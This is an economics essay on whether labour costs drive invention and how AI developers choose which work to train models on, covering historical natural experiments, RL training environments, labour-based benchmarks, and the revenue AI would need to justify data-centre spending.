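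A much larger shock came at the end of 1964, when the US government ended the Bracero programme, under which nearly half a million Mexicans a year had come to do seasonal work on American farms. The government hoped to raise the wages of American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used government archives to measure how heavily each state had relied on braceros. In a typical state with many braceros, where they made up about 30% of seasonal farm labour, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers had changed nothing else, or 3% if farmers had adjusted only the amount of equipment they used. Clemens and colleagues rejected both predictions and found no sign that wages rose faster in the states that lost the most workers.

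California's tomato growers seem to have bought machines instead. A harvester that roughly doubled what each worker could pick had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers wanted it until the braceros left. They then adopted it almost at once. Growers in Ohio, who had not depended on braceros, did not adopt it then. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops, and for five of them production in the states that had used more braceros showed a large and lasting fall relative to the states that had used fewer.

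Machine use can rise while wages stay flat if machines are a good substitute for workers. When growers are using both hand-picking and harvesters, a shortage of pickers leads more growers to switch to harvesters, which keeps the wage from rising. An economist who looked only at wages would miss the increased demand for machines.

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) comes closest to testing Hicks's actual claim. San used a text search to match patents to crops, and found that patenting rose sharply after 1964 for the crops that had lost the most workers. The increase was greater for technology related to labour-intensive tasks, as one would expect if inventors were responding to the loss of workers. Farm values suggest that the owners were still worse off than before and, like the Mississippi planters, would have preferred the cheap labour to the better machines.

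A patent doesn't prove that a machine works or that anyone buys it. The comparison between crops can't show whether the country produced more inventions in total or engineers only moved to the crops that were in trouble. That leaves a serious gap in the evidence on whether wages sustain technical progress in general.

### Patents, wages and ageing

In *Automating Labor*, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2019) found that a 10% rise in the pay of low-skilled workers went with 20 to 40% more automation patents in machinery. They identified these patents by searching for keywords, and estimated the wages relevant to each inventing firm from the countries where it had previously sought patents. Higher pay for skilled workers tended to reduce the number of automation patents, probably because firms need skilled people to run automated machinery. The study therefore doesn't support a general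 rule that costly labour of every kind encourages automation.

Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020), in *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation*, studied how more plentiful labour affects invention. Germany assigned ethnic German immigrants to particular regions in the 1990s and 2000s, which makes this a cleaner test than most because the newcomers could not all head for the places with the most jobs. One additional worker for every 1,000 manual and unskilled workers reduced automation innovation in a region by about 0.05 patents, with the strongest effect after two years. The effect appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers. It is a little surprising that local labour supply affected inventors, since a machine built in one region can be sold elsewhere, but perhaps many of these firms were inventing for their own factories.

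Robots mostly do the sort of manual factory work that middle-aged people do, and such workers become scarce as a country ages. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that aged faster adopted more robots and patented more automation technology. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. However, some ageing countries, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, are also rich manufacturing countries whose industries might have bought robots anyway. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which industrial robots could not have affected. The size of the effect remains somewhat uncertain because there are so few countries to compare.

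### Were British wages high?

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because British wages were unusually high. In Acemoglu's account of Allen's evidence, British inventors developed three 18th-century cotton machines (the spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine), and British manufacturers adopted them quickly. French and Indian manufacturers were much slower, which Allen attributes to lower wages, since the machines saved less money where labour was cheaper. The historian Mark Elvin makes a similar argument about China, where hemp spinners had a sophisticated wheel in the 14th century. He argues that later generations abandoned it and never used it for cotton largely because labour was so cheap.

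Critics dispute whether British wages were high. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected evidence on what British hand spinners earned from the late 16th century onwards. Most spinners were women and children, whose pay historians had often ignored. They found that this pay was low and rose little before the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared. If they are right, the machines that began the Industrial Revolution replaced some of the lowest-paid workers in Britain.

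Another criticism is that high British wages did not make British labour expensive. Joel Mokyr and others argue that British workers were better fed and more skilled than French ones. A worker who earns twice as much and produces twice as much cloth costs his employer the same per piece, so his higher wage gives the employer no extra reason to replace him with a machine.

Allen has defended his view, and the dispute continues. His account of why the machines spread faster in Britain seems stronger than his account of why people invented them there, for which there are rival explanations based on Britain's skilled mechanics and scientific culture. Low pay for spinners doesn't rule out an economic motive. Replacing one poorly paid spinner saves little, but hand-spinning was among the most common jobs in the country, so its total cost was large, and an inventor may care more about that total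 than about the wage.

### The long wait for automatic telephones

Even an invention that saves much labour can take decades to replace many workers. Early telephone exchanges employed operators, nearly all of them young women, who connected each call by hand. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, patented an automatic switch in 1891. According to a well-known story, he invented it because he believed an operator was sending his calls to a rival undertaker. If the story is true, the invention was not a response to high wages.

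AT&T dominated the American telephone business, and operators once made up more than half its workforce, so it had as strong a reason to automate as any employer in the country. Yet it began automating only in the late 1910s, had converted a little over half of its network by 1940, and did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why this took so long. AT&T had built its billing, its equipment and its customers' habits around the operators, who did many small jobs besides connecting calls. Before it could replace the operators, it had to redesign the switches and much of the company to fit each other.

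Automation also paid off much sooner in cities than in small towns. Manual switching became far more awkward as exchanges grew, because an exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. A few operators could manage a small town's exchange, so AT&T was probably right to wait for much of the delay, at least in small towns. An inventor who in 1891 expected to profit from replacing every operator would still have been badly disappointed, and Strowger's patents expired long before most of the operators left.

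### From farm machines to general models

Most of this evidence concerns machines that do one kind of manual work. The reward for inventing a tomato harvester, for example, depends on the wages of tomato pickers. An AI developer sells one general model to firms in many trades, so the potential reward is larger and depends less on wages in any one trade.

Suppose a seller can earn 1% of the wages in each occupation that its product serves, and each occupation has a wage bill of $100 billion. A specialised tool for one occupation brings in $1 billion a year, while a general model that serves fifty brings in $50 billion. If each costs $10 billion to develop and stays useful for five years, the specialised tool loses money and the general model recovers its cost in a few months. If wages in one occupation then rise by a fifth, revenue from the specialised tool for that occupation rises by 20%,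 but revenue from the general model rises by only 0.4%, which may be too little to affect its developer's decisions.

The natural experiments therefore support the AI argument less directly than they seem to. They measure how inventors respond when one group of workers becomes scarcer or more expensive than another. No region or industry has had a sudden change in the price of all cognitive work while a similar one did not, so nobody has a comparable estimate for general AI models. The finding that a 10% rise in low-skilled pay goes with 20 to 40% more automation patents can't be applied to the whole $62 trillion wage bill, especially since higher pay for skilled workers had the opposite effect. That opposite effect may not carry over to AI either, because skilled workers ran the machines in those factories, whereas an AI model can do some of the skilled work itself.

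For general models, market size is probably a better guide to invention than labour scarcity. Drug research gives some support for this. In 2004, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that companies introduced more new drugs for growing age groups. A large market can attract invention even if wages are not rising and workers are plentiful. A developer might still favour an occupation with unusually high pay when deciding what to train a model to do, but a fall in that pay would give the developer little reason to stop work on the model.

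Acemoglu's condition about the marginal product of labour still matters, but a general model may meet it in some uses and not in others. The same model can take over a clerk's work in one firm and make an engineer more valuable in another. A shortage of clerks would make the model more profitable, while a shortage of engineers would shrink its market. These effects might partly cancel out across the economy, which is another reason to expect only a loose connection between overall wages and the pace of AI research.

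None of the studies shows that inventors succeed because employers need them to. When the braceros left, strawberry growers had at least as much reason to want a harvester as tomato growers did, but sixty years later people still pick most strawberries by hand.

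## Which skills AI developers choose to train

A developer that sells one general model to every trade still has to choose which work to train it on, because researchers, compute and good training material are limited. Developers made their first serious effort in software, although other occupations earn more in total, so they were not choosing by total wages alone.

### Why software came first

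Four facts favoured training AI to write software, though they didn't matter equally: programmers are expensive, a computer can check much of their work, a lot of that work is public, and AI developers employ many programmers themselves.

If AI developers had chosen which skills to train based on total pay alone, they would have favored other work over software development. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey for May 2023, about 1.7 million software developers earned an average of $138,000, or roughly $230 billion in total. More than ten million managers earned almost the same average, for a total of about $1.4 trillion. Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners earned about $950 billion in total.

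Software is much easier to check than many other kinds of work because programmers can write tests, which are small programs that run the code and report whether it does what it should. If a developer trains a model on a million attempts at a task, tests might check them all for a few thousand dollars, whereas experts charging $50 a check would cost $50 million. Some work can't be checked promptly at any price. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and a manager never finds out how a rejected plan would have turned out.

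The supply of examples also helped AI developers train models to code. Millions of programmers publish their code, along with bug reports and fixes. Medical records are mostly private, and much of management happens in meetings that nobody writes down. But plentiful data can't be the whole explanation, since the internet holds far more ordinary prose than code. Models learnt to write fluent prose early, but improving their prose further has been harder because readers disagree about which of two essays is better.

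The fourth advantage is that an AI developer's own staff can try a coding model, quickly notice its mistakes and save time when it improves. They would need a hospital's cooperation to learn as much about a medical model.

Comparing mathematics with management helps separate these causes. The United States employs only a few thousand people under the job title of mathematician, so automating their work would save little in wages. Yet developers have trained their models heavily on mathematical problems, whose answers a computer can often check. Management has a huge payroll, but there is almost no way to score an answer to a management problem, and developers have trained their models much less on it. The comparison is imperfect because developers also value mathematics for prestige and hope that it improves a model's general reasoning. Still, it suggests that ease of checking influenced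 what developers trained first more than potential wage savings did.

Income probably had more influence on which skills developers kept training. Coding became a large business, unlike mathematics. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) describes programming as one of the most profitable and most contested uses of AI. That income gives developers a reason to keep spending on coding skills long after the easy gains are gone, and to look for other well-paid work they could train models to do in the same way.

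### Turning paid work into training material

Checking a model's work costs almost nothing in software, but developers have to pay for checks to extend the method to banking or law. They would need such checks, for example, to train a model to value companies as an investment banker would.

1. A banker writes a realistic assignment, attaches the accounts and other files, and draws up a scoring rule, known as a rubric. It might give one point for using the right year's figures, another for subtracting the company's debt, and so on up to ten.
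2. A specialist firm builds an environment, which is a simulated workplace with a spreadsheet, an email inbox and whatever else the assignment needs.
3. The model attempts the assignment several times, and a program or a second model scores each attempt against the rubric.
4. The developer's training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the better attempts.

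In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same assignment several times, and training compares each score with the average. If four attempts score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6, so training strengthens the choices that led to the 9, leaves those behind the 6 roughly as they were, and weakens the rest. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. An assignment is therefore useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As models improve, old assignments stop being useful, and developers have to buy harder ones.

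Developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the major recent gains in capability came from devoting more compute to it.

Developers will also pay for good assignments because of what they spend on compute. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a million tokens cost $15, one attempt costs $7.50. With 64 attempts in each of five rounds of training, the developer spends $2,400 on one assignment. Ten hours of an expert's time at $85 an hour would add $850. A developer who halved the expert's bill by accepting a muddled rubric could waste the $2,400 or train the model to do the wrong thing.

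#### Mercor

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment company, supplies the experts. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025) summarises an interview in which Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a move towards professional work such as financial analysis. Experts write the rubrics for these tasks because automatic scoring doesn't work well enough.

Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $2 billion in June 2026, according to Sacra. By November Foody was claiming $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That figure is the latest month's $250 million multiplied by twelve, and it includes the money that Mercor passes on to its experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports from leaked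 financial documents that the experts receive about two-thirds of revenue. Mercor would therefore keep about $1 billion before its other costs. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $20 billion that month, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

Nearly all of this money comes from companies that make AI models. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from such companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers. Mercor said in late 2025 that its experts earned about $85 an hour on average. If that rate still held, two-thirds of the half-year's revenue bought about 4.8 million hours of their time, equivalent to 4,600 people working full-time for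 six months.

Relying on so few customers is risky. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor had lost its business with Meta a few months earlier because of a security breach. Mercor has told investors it expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with ordinary companies and AI start-ups providing the rest. Mercor has an incentive to predict this because it is raising money. If the prediction comes true, more of the decisions about what to train will pass from AI developers to employers, who know which of their own labour costs they want to cut.

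Inc. Russia reports that, among Mercor's competitors, Handshake had passed $1 billion in gross annualised revenue and Micro1 had reached $500 million by the summer of 2026. Micro1 sells some of its data to several customers at once and earns a gross margin of 80 to 90% on those sales. Resale lowers the cost of teaching a skill to each additional model, but it also gives each developer that buys the data less of a lead over its rivals.

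#### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize, which builds training environments, in April 2025 with two colleagues from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The founders were unusually open about the wages they were targeting. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) quotes the company's website, which described its potential market as "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

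Mechanize sells its environments to AI developers and does not train models itself. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes simulated offices with email, Slack, code editors and browsers. Besiroglu compared these offices to "a very boring video game".

Mechanize wanted to automate every job and had a strong financial motive to pursue the most valuable work, but it began with software, where results are easy to check. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company published a test that gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. An emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another, and a computer can check whether it runs the old games properly.

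In April 2026 investors put $9.1 million into Mechanize at a valuation of $500 million. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million for each of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees. Under the proposed terms, Google would hire some of them and license the technology non-exclusively. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu had already joined DeepMind, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026). Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in programming, so the price is good evidence of what coding skill is worth to a developer, but much weaker evidence about the other $60 trillion.

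Other firms are building environments for office work. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that AI developers pay start-ups to copy popular programs such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can practise on them. One start-up, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million. Stanciuc (2026) describes a smaller newcomer with the same idea in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. According to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year, though they may not have spent it. High pay influences research most clearly in office work, since developers would hardly consider such sums for accounting and sales software if they cared only about what is easy to check.

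### Tests built from paid jobs

Developers also use test scores to choose what to improve, and since 2025 they have had several tests made from work that someone had paid for.

In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a test made up of 1,488 jobs that the software company Expensify had posted on the freelance site Upwork for a total of $1 million. The coding jobs range from $50 repairs to a $32,000 feature. Automatic tests imitate a user to check whether the finished software works. In the management jobs, the model picks the best of several proposals and scores a point if the real manager made the same choice. The best early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26% of the coding jobs and 45% of the management jobs in the public part of the test. By November 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 80% on the coding jobs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though it had revised the test in between.

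OpenAI used total wages directly to choose the occupations for GDPval, which followed in September 2025. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, and in each of them picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the launch, won or tied in 48% of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

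The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. Its 240 projects came from freelancers and included animation, architecture and game design. A project took a person 29 hours on average and cost about $630. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached a little under 4%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

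The gap between the two tests is partly due to the kinds of work they cover, since developers have had less reason to train models in animation than in law. The length of the work also matters. If a project must meet 30 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it satisfies all 30 in only 4% of projects. On a short task with five requirements, the same model would succeed 59% of the time. If it improves to 98% per requirement, its success rate on the long projects rises to 55%. A very low score on long projects therefore doesn't rule out a high score soon.

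None of these scores includes the cost of checking the work, and an employer can't tell in advance which 17% of GPT-5.4's results experts would rate below a person's.

GDPval is unusual in following wages so closely. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Zora Wang and colleagues matched 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing about 72,000 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in a US job classification. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming and poorly reflect where people work and where the economic value lies.

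This is evidence against the idea that research closely follows the wage bill, but published benchmarks are mostly about code because those are cheap to build and run. What developers buy from Mercor or Fleet is private and may match the distribution of wages much more closely. Even a developer who cared only about profit wouldn't copy the distribution of employment, since many people do physical work that a language model can't do.

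### Does research lean too far towards replacement?

Some economists think that AI developers focus too much on replacing workers and too little on helping them do their jobs better. Erik Brynjolfsson makes this case in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person. He argues that workers whose labour remains necessary can bargain for a share of the gains from technology. If machines imitate people closely enough to replace them, workers lose that bargaining power and the political influence they would need to change the outcome.

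Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitation limits what AI can achieve. He argues that if every job in ancient Greece had been automated, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots, tunics and horse-drawn carts with almost no labour, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. One might object that inventing would have been automated too, so new products could still have appeared. This objection weakens his point about living standards but doesn't affect his point about bargaining power.

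The argument also depends on the market getting the balance wrong. In a 2019 column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave several reasons why it would. Once automation is ahead of other approaches, it attracts more investment because that is where the market already is. A few large technology companies, whose business models favour automation, pay for most of the research. An inventor who creates new work for people also benefits workers and firms that never pay the inventor.

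Their last reason is that tax favours machines over labour. Suppose an employee costs a firm $100 a day, including $25 in tax, and an untaxed machine does the same work for $90. The firm saves $10 by buying the machine, but the government loses $25. Together they are $15 worse off, before counting any loss to the employee. Firms can therefore profit from machines that are barely better than people, or even somewhat worse.

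Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks lead researchers to improve the skills a model needs to work alone. Nearly all benchmarks compare a model working alone with a human working alone, so researchers get little credit for a model that asks a good question, admits uncertainty or helps its user learn. The paper proposes measuring how much a person achieves with the model's help. It also cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others which suggests that the most accurate model can be a worse partner than a slightly less accurate one, because people find the more accurate model's mistakes harder to predict.

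Kulveit and colleagues admit that tests with people are slow and expensive. If 200 professionals each spend an hour with a model at $85 an hour, one test costs $17,000, and comparing a hundred versions during training would cost $1.7 million. An automatic test costs far less and finishes overnight. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, since a person would have to take part in every attempt. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using models that imitate users for early trials and real people only for systems close to release, though they concede that simulated users probably show less fatigue and bias than real people.

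Research may favour replacing workers, even if developers don't particularly want to save on wages, because a model that works alone is cheaper to score. Software work came first for much the same reason. Raising the tax on machines might do little to change this, but a cheap and reliable way to test models with people might do more.

#### Replies to the criticism

Developers can also make money from AI that helps workers. The software company that doubled its pull requests was willing to pay for AI tools, apparently without cutting its staff. But this incentive may not be strong enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo were concerned about benefits that inventors aren't paid for, such as the wages in an occupation that a new tool makes possible.

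A second reply is that the same model serves both purposes. A model has to understand contracts whether it helps a lawyer or replaces her, and most training improves this kind of general skill. I find no good way to classify a rubric for contract review as training for one purpose or the other, and a developer probably couldn't either. Some training does favor one purpose, though. An environment that rewards 24 hours of unattended work gives a model no practice in consulting anyone, and a model that seldom asks questions is more useful to an employer who wants to replace the lawyer than to the lawyer herself.

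The third reply is that users decide. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who decides how much of her limited time to spend supervising an AI tool. She adopts the tool only if it helps with whatever most limits her output. If it draws charts ten times as fast as she does but her job rarely needs a chart, she gains nothing by supervising it. Over a range of capability, she uses the tool for part of her work and does the rest herself. Near the point where a tool becomes worth using, a small improvement can greatly increase the number of workers who adopt it.

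If workers have that choice, a developer that wants many users has to train skills that complement theirs. Anthropic's user data offer some support for this. Kulveit and colleagues note that Anthropic most recently classed 52% of tasks as augmenting the user's work, up from 47% in 2025. But Koren and colleagues' model holds the match between worker and job fixed, so the worker keeps her job whatever happens. When the firm decides how to use AI, as when it builds Claude into its own software, it mostly has Claude do the whole task. The argument is therefore much stronger for a chat assistant than for software that an employer builds into its back office.

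The critics seem right that tests and training environments favour models that work alone. Their claim that a different research aim would have very different effects on jobs is less convincing, because employers could also cut staff by using models trained for teamwork.

### Workers as a source of data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) instead attributes the direction of AI to the data that work produces. In the model, doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, so workers train the machines that replace them. Machines take over tasks with a lot of data first, then produce still more data by doing them.

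Whether the leading tasks extend their lead depends on how much productivity responds to data (the elasticity η) and how readily buyers replace one task's output with another's (σ). Suppose machines already do two tasks, and there is four times as much data on the first. If η is 0.5, machines are twice as productive at the first task (4^0.5 = 2), so its output costs half as much.

| σ | Output of the first task relative to the second | Relative stock of data |
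|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 4, and falling |
| 2 | × 4 | × 4, and stable |
| 3 | × 8 | × 4, and rising |

When σ is 1, new data on the first task arrives twice as fast, but that task already has four times as much data, so the second task catches up. When σ is 3, data on the first task arrives eight times as fast and its lead grows. The threshold is σ = 1/η, which is 2 in this example. Below it, machines eventually take over nearly every task. Above it, they may remain concentrated in a few tasks with plenty of data, while people keep the others and their wages continue to rise. If data on one task also helps with others, and these links connect the whole economy, machines take over nearly everything in the long run even when σ is above the threshold.

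Even then, automation is slow towards the end if the stock of machines doesn't grow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it halved between the tenth year and the twentieth, for example, it would take until the fortieth to halve again.

Farboodi and colleagues find that the market usually gets the direction wrong, because no firm considers how its production adds to everyone's data. If σ is below the threshold, a planner would at first move machines towards tasks with little data, because these hold back the rest of the economy. Today that might mean less coding and more nursing. A planner would instead concentrate machines even more than the market does on tasks with plenty of data if σ is above the threshold. AI research could therefore be focused too little on software, rather than too much as is commonly complained, but nobody has measured σ and η well enough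 to tell.

In the model, data is a free by-product of work. That assumption is reasonable for public code but less so for banking and medicine, because the records there are private or leave out the reasoning behind a decision. Developers therefore pay bankers and doctors through Mercor to write that reasoning down.

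## How saved wages become research funding

Developers can pay for experts and data centres only if they receive some of the wages that employers save, or if investors expect them to. Most of the saving may never reach developers. Suppose employers stop paying $1 trillion a year in wages because AI does the work. They won't pay developers $1 trillion for the AI, since they would then gain nothing by switching. If two developers sell models that can do the work, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and the price drops towards the cost of running a model. Employers then keep most of the $1 trillion, but they also compete with each other. Once every accountancy firm can prepare a tax return at half the cost, one of them will cut its fee and the others will have to follow, so much of the saving goes to their clients.

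The captured share is the part of the value created by automation that developers keep as revenue. At a captured share of 2%, developers earn $20 billion a year from the $1 trillion of replaced wages. They earn $80 billion at 8%, $250 billion at 25% and $500 billion at 50%.

Bank of America expects AI agents to do a tenth of the work in seven white-collar functions by 2030, according to *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, a Business Times column by a venture investor. The bank puts global wages in those functions at $18.6 trillion a year and expects sellers of the agents to earn about $155 billion, or roughly 8% of the wages for the work the agents take over. The column estimates that Western companies already earn roughly $200 billion a year from AI, so either 8% is too low or much of today's revenue comes from something other than replacing office staff.

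History suggests that innovators keep only a small share of the benefit they create. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. Their share began at about 7% and shrank as others caught up. If profit shrinks by a fifth each year, an innovator who starts with 7 cents of every dollar of benefit has 2.3 cents after five years and less than one after ten, while customers keep benefiting.

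Nordhaus, however, measured profit above the ordinary return on capital, while "captured share" here means revenue, much of which is spent on chips, power and staff. A developer could take 10% of the value as revenue and keep 2% as profit, so his estimate doesn't contradict Bank of America's.

He also used the idea to examine the stock market boom of the late 1990s. In his example, productivity growth in the "new economy" jumps from 5% to 15% a year. If its companies kept 90% of the benefit, their value would rise by $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise in their market value between 1995 and 2000. Shareholders were paying as though these companies would keep about forty times the portion of the benefit that companies had kept historically.

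### What holds the price down

The price of a fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The most advanced models are getting cheaper too, though less steeply. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

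Part of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Any firm with enough chips can sell access to them, so their price stays close to the cost of compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that uses $2 of compute and sells a billion such tasks a month. It earns $8 billion a month above the cost of compute until an open-weight model can do the task equally well. If that takes three months, the developer has $24 billion for research, and if it takes a year, $96 billion. Closed models probably keep their commercial lead longer than their lead on benchmarks, since employers need time to switch and will pay extra for a model they trust.

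Large customers have started to look for alternatives. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said that Microsoft aimed to reduce and eventually end its payments to the company (Buntz, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, 2026). SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told Big Technology that his company doesn't always need the best model (*Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*, 2026). Distributors also take a share of revenue. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and sales, marketing and distribution absorbed 19% of revenue (Hindustan Times, *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, 2026).

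Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. This is good evidence that competition has not yet removed the profit from selling AI, but the margin may depend heavily on a shortage of compute. Anthropic says that demand has exceeded the compute it can get, and a seller who can't serve everyone has little reason to cut prices. The many data centres now under construction could end that shortage.

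Competition lowers the share of saved wages that developers capture, which leaves less money for research, but it also gives each developer more reason to spend that money on research. A developer can charge a premium only for what its rivals can't yet do, so it has to keep adding abilities to maintain the premium. A monopolist with the same model could collect money from it for years while improving it slowly.

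### What investors have to believe

The sums now going into data centres make sense only if revenue becomes very large. The Business Times works out how large:

1. The big cloud companies will soon spend about $1 trillion a year. A quarter of that replaces older equipment, which leaves $750 billion for AI.
2. Servers last six years, so each year's purchases add $125 billion to annual depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment losing its value. After six years of such purchases, depreciation reaches $750 billion a year.
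3. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, power, staff, sales and other running costs come to about twice depreciation. The same ratio adds $1.5 trillion and brings total costs to $2.25 trillion a year.
4. If the cloud companies want an operating margin of 25%, costs can be only three-quarters of revenue. They therefore need revenue of $3 trillion.

This is about 4.5% of the $66 trillion that the world pays for work in 2026. The cloud companies would collect some of it from firms like Anthropic, which have to charge their customers more than they pay for compute. The Business Times gives such firms a gross margin of 50%, so if they rented all of the compute, end-users would have to spend $6 trillion, or 9% of the wage bill. When Google sells its own model directly to an employer, there is no second margin, so the true figure on these assumptions is between $3 trillion and $6 trillion.

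The assumption that servers last six years matters less than the ratio of other costs to depreciation. If chips last only four years, depreciation still levels off at $750 billion, but sooner. Because AI data centres are full of expensive chips, power and staff may add less to each dollar of depreciation than they do in an ordinary cloud business. If they add one dollar instead of two, the cloud companies need $2 trillion.

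Combining these hurdles with the captured share gives the amount of work that AI would have to replace if wages were the only source of revenue:

| Captured share | Wages replaced to earn $3 trillion | Wages replaced to earn $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $150 trillion | $300 trillion |
| 8% | $37.5 trillion | $75 trillion |
| 25% | $12 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 50% | $6 trillion | $12 trillion |

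If AI sellers capture 8% of saved wages, Bank of America's figure, AI would have to replace nearly all of the world's $20–40 trillion of cognitive work to reach even the lower hurdle. If they capture 25%, it would have to replace between a third and three-fifths. Investors who expect saved wages alone to pay for the data centres must therefore expect sellers to keep much more than 8%, or expect construction to slow.

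If the same $6 trillion came from augmenting roughly 800 million knowledge workers, employers would have to spend $625 a month on each. List prices are $20 to $25 a month for a standard business seat and about $100 for a heavy user's. But a few employers already pay more than $625. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then set a cap of $1,500 a month for each employee, according to Buntz, and the software company that doubled its pull requests was spending $856 on Claude Code for each active developer. The price isn't absurd for well-paid programmers in rich countries, but it is very hard to imagine an employer paying it for a clerk who earns $600 a month.

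#### Other hurdles

The consultancy Bain also arrives at $6 trillion, by 2031, but the agreement is a coincidence. Bain expects AI infrastructure spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year and assumes that capital spending is about a quarter of revenue, as it is for cloud providers, according to The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026). The same rule gives $3 trillion for spending of $750 billion. The two estimates match because Bain expects twice as much spending, while the column adds a second layer of margin. Such estimates also change a lot with industry sentiment. A year earlier, Bain had put the revenue needed by 2030 at $2 trillion, according to ServerNews' *К 2031 году ИИ-индустрия должна приносить $6 трлн ежегодно*.

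Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* cites The Economist's estimate of about $3 trillion for the whole industry by 2030, and adds that this is almost a tenth of pay in rich countries. That share is higher than 4.5% only because it excludes pay in the rest of the world.

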